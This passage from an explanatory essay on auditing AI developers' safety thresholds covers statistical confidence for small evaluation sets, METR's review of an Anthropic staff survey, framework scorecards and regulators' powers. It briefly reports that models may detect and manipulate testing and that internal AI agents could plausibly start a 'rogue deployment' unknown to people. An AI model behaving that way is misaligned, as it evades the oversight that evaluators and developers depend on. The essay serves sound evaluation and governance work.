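√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.395 × 0.605 / 42) = 0.075,

where p is the pass rate and n is the number of problems. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score. If testers repeated the exercise with many sets of problems, about 95% of such intervals would contain the model's true pass rate. Here the interval runs from about 25% to 54%, so the model was not clearly below 50%.

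For the whole interval to fall below 50%, Opus 4 would have had to solve fewer than 15 of the 42 problems. At the same 39.5% pass rate, Anthropic would have needed 84 problems, twice as many as it used.

This calculation treats the 42 problems as a random sample of a larger class of tasks. The uncertainty about other tasks matters because Anthropic's threshold was about its engineers' work in general. If only those 42 problems mattered, 16.6 would simply be less than 21. The formula also treats each problem as a single pass or fail, but 16.6 is an average over repeated runs, so the true interval is probably a little narrower.

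When there are few passes, an auditor can avoid the approximation by calculating how often a model exactly at the cutoff would do at least as well. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials at removing near-duplicates, where the cutoff was 20%. A model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed 15 or more times in about 3% of such tests, so Opus 4 was probably above the cutoff. Eight passes in 29 trials, or 28%, would be much weaker evidence, because a model at exactly 20% would do at least that well about 21% of the time.

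A developer still couldn't treat eight passes in 29 as reassuring, because the 20% figure is a rule-out cutoff and the developer has to show that the model is below it. To be 95% confident of this, the developer could accept at most one pass in 29 trials, or four in 46.

Some test sets are too small for any such cutoff. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on four challenges that involved attacking several machines on a network, and the model solved two. The exact 95% confidence interval for that success rate is 7% to 93%. Anthropic set no formal cutoff for cyberattacks and counted any success on these challenges as significant, which is a more sensible way to use four results than a cutoff.

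### Fifty-nine trials without a failure

xAI's old limit, an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted questions, requires a different calculation because a good model should fail very rarely. If the true failure rate is 5%, the chance of n trials without a failure is 0.95^n. This falls below 5% for the first time at 59 trials, where it is 4.8%. A tester who sees no failures in 59 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 20. After only 20 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

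The number of failure-free trials needed to confirm a small limit on the failure rate is about three divided by that limit. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 trials, and aviation's limit of one in a billion would take about three billion flight hours.

Good models will often fail a test that allows no failures. A model that answers only 1% of restricted questions would answer at least one of the 59 about 45% of the time. Testers can allow a few failures if they run more trials and decide in advance how many to allow.

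| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 20 | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1 in 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

A developer that stops testing as soon as the result looks good can't use these figures, because it gives itself several chances to pass.

The figures also hold only if the trials are independent. Suppose a test has 60 prompts, five rewordings of each of 12 questions. If the correlation between results for the same question is 0.5, the 60 prompts provide only as much information as 20 independent ones. If none of the 60 produced a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

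Test prompts are also not a random sample of real use, and running more trials doesn't fix this. Attackers keep using whichever prompts work, and these may differ from the ones testers thought were relevant. The interval applies only to prompts like those in the test, and the answer rate on other prompts may be far outside it. Grok 4.6's results, for example, ranged from 0% to about 41% depending on who wrote the questions.

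Sampling real conversations works well for measuring false alarms, because harmless messages are common. It is much less useful for measuring missed attacks. If one conversation in a million is dangerous, a random sample of 100,000 has a 90% chance of containing none.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic writes in its current policy that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. An auditor should therefore treat a confidence interval as the minimum uncertainty in a result.

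### If the number had been different

The auditor can next check whether a different cutoff would have changed the decision. A cutoff of half instead of four fifths would have changed Opus 4's result on the biological weapons questions, but not its safeguards, because Anthropic applied the stronger ones anyway. In a case like this, the auditor should find and examine the actual basis for the choice of safeguards.

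The main evidence on Claude Opus 4.6's ability to do AI research was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because the model had mastered most of the automated tests. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey. The key survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

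The survey would have recorded a unanimous "unlikely" even if all 16 people had put the chance at 40%. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. With either change, the same opinions might have led to a different conclusion about the risk.

Five of the 16 people surveyed had at first chosen an answer that implied more risk. Anthropic sent them follow-up messages, and then reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also thought the survey's title and wording might lead people to understate what the model could do. One heading, for example, referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

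METR agreed that the risk was very low, but called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish that. It relied on its own tests rather than the survey, and on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research.

This is close to a full audit of a cutoff, but it depended on access to survey questions and follow-up details that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review. It allowed publication and removed nothing, but METR wants such powers limited in future to redacting sensitive information. The review was also slow. METR began on 6 March and published on 8 May, by which time Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the review did not cover.

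### Who can change it

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and list the differences in a changelog.

This procedure covers the policy but not the cutoffs for individual tests, which Anthropic publishes in system cards and risk reports. The 5× uplift cutoff was missing from the results table in February 2026, and the policy's changelog doesn't mention it. An auditor would want a similar record for every cutoff, with the old number, the new one, the date, the reason, and the results the company had seen by then.

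*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) tracked such changes as part of a wider comparison. The researchers work at SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management. They scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard, with five steps in between. One researcher initially scored three of the groups and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

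Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The risk analysis scores matter most for cutoffs because they cover the level of risk a company accepts, the indicators it measures, and the link between the two. The median score was 17%, and even the best practices combined would score only 39%, the lowest of the four groups.

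| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Defining a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | Below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | Below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |

None of the twelve companies stated a risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, and none described how it had chosen one. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned models exploratory and declined to attach acceptance criteria to them.

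Google DeepMind and xAI both rewrote their frameworks during the study, and each weakened some commitments without a clear justification. Google DeepMind had described one threshold for AI research as substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. The next version changed the baseline to "historical rates" and dropped the "2x". The company also merged two cyber thresholds that had quantitative benchmarks into one definition, and replaced a promise to update its safety arguments with a statement that it may do so. xAI had committed to letting outside testers attack its safeguards. Six months later it wrote only that it "may" give such testers unredacted versions of its publications.

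Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may change a commitment because it has learned that the earlier version was badly designed, or may change the wording but not its practice. Without a changelog that gives reasons, outsiders can't distinguish these cases from a retreat. Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite as a counterexample, because the company dropped a major commitment but explained why at length.

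The scores have limits that matter for an audit. Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, so a careful company that publishes little scores badly. They gave credit for having a threshold even if it was too high to catch a dangerous model. They assessed Anthropic's policy from May 2025, not the current one. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, one of the twelve companies. Their judgements are also open to dispute. They gave no company more than 10% for measurable limits on safeguards and cited a required refusal rate as an example of what was missing, but xAI's limit of 1 in 20 looks much like one. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can find the specific judgements they disagree with.

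### What reviewers and regulators can ask for

Under Anthropic's current policy, an external reviewer receives the company's risk report with only the redactions the law requires. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. The reviewer can't have a financial stake in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund objected that the policy requires such a review only under narrow conditions.

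A reviewer could ask where a cutoff came from. In an earlier review of a report on sabotage by AI, METR (2026) had access to an unredacted version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. But Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to record a reason for each number, so there may not be one. A separate yearly review by a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

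Anthropic must also report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described. An auditor needs this information because a cutoff protects nobody if the action attached to it doesn't happen. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its biological weapons filters were off. Anthropic also downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February.

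Other outsiders have had access by agreement. The US and UK government institutes for AI safety tested Opus 4 before its release, and Anthropic promised them a minimally redacted copy of its capabilities report. In the first half of 2026, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without people's knowledge. METR reached this conclusion without relying on any company's cutoffs, but it needed the companies' consent to do the work.

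Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Evaluating a model can show whether it crosses a cutoff, but not why the company chose that cutoff. The Commission can look for the reasons through the Code of Practice, which requires only signatories to justify their thresholds. Those companies send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so the public may never see the full explanation.

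California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their published frameworks, and it requires them to submit regular summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. New York's rules, which are not yet in force, are similar. Neither state asks for the calculation behind a number. The fines may discourage developers from setting numerical limits, because it is easier to prove that a model broke a limit of 1 in 20 than that its risk was not "acceptable". Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would legally count as a violation.

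Of these arrangements, only the EU's code includes a direct request for the reasons behind a threshold. An external reviewer at Anthropic can obtain those reasons by asking, if Anthropic has written them down.

### The case against fixed public cutoffs

A fixed cutoff gives a developer a reason to stay just below it. The developer can test less thoroughly, tune the model to the test, or decline to declare a threshold crossed. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this problem as a reason for abandoning its earlier system. Crossing a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare one crossed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were also distorting Anthropic's safety work.

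The risk that a developer will game the tests is a good argument for having outsiders run them with questions the developer hasn't seen. It is a weaker argument against having a cutoff, because a company that fears a damaging result has the same incentive to bias its judgement when there is no number.

Test questions and grading rubrics are the main materials that need to stay secret, because they could help an attacker. The hash method protects a cutoff from later changes without publishing it, and an auditor can see the other secret material by signing a confidentiality agreement.

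The most serious objection to fixing cutoffs in advance is that tests change quickly. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024 because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also thought that predefined tests might miss new risks or be much stricter than the real danger required. This worry was justified, since many of its cutoffs soon became useless as models mastered the tests. A company could still fix each new cutoff shortly before running the test and record it in a dated note, without a board meeting.

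Anthropic now prefers to make a structured argument that its models are safe, which safety engineers call a safety case. Stelling and colleagues describe three common types for AI. A developer can argue that the model can't do serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it could, or that the model is unlikely to try. The argument can draw on many kinds of evidence, and the developer can revise it when one test stops being useful. In the town by the river, this would mean replacing the siren at 4.0 metres with an engineer's report on the levee, the forecast and the wells. The engineer could warn of water coming down the side stream, which the gauge would miss.

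An outsider would find a developer's risk assessment much harder to check than a numerical cutoff. Anthropic concedes part of this, writing that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties, such as regulators, decide which arguments are adequate. Williams and Freund point out that until they do, Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and decides what to redact. They still prefer the new policy on balance, because they think it is better for a company to be open about what it will do than to make a commitment it won't keep. thezvi is harsher, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

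METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report supports both sides. The report's argument covered questions that no test score could settle, and experts could find its weak points. But it took them about two months, with access to private documents, to establish that the evidence didn't support the conclusion. Anyone can see in a few seconds that 16.6 is less than 21, although that comparison may be a poor guide to danger.

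A developer can write a safety argument and also state in advance which results would make it withdraw the argument. Before surveying 16 of its staff about Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic could have written that it would no longer call the risk very low if three or more of them put the model's chance of replacing a researcher above 10%. That cutoff would also have been a convention, but METR could have checked the survey answers against it.
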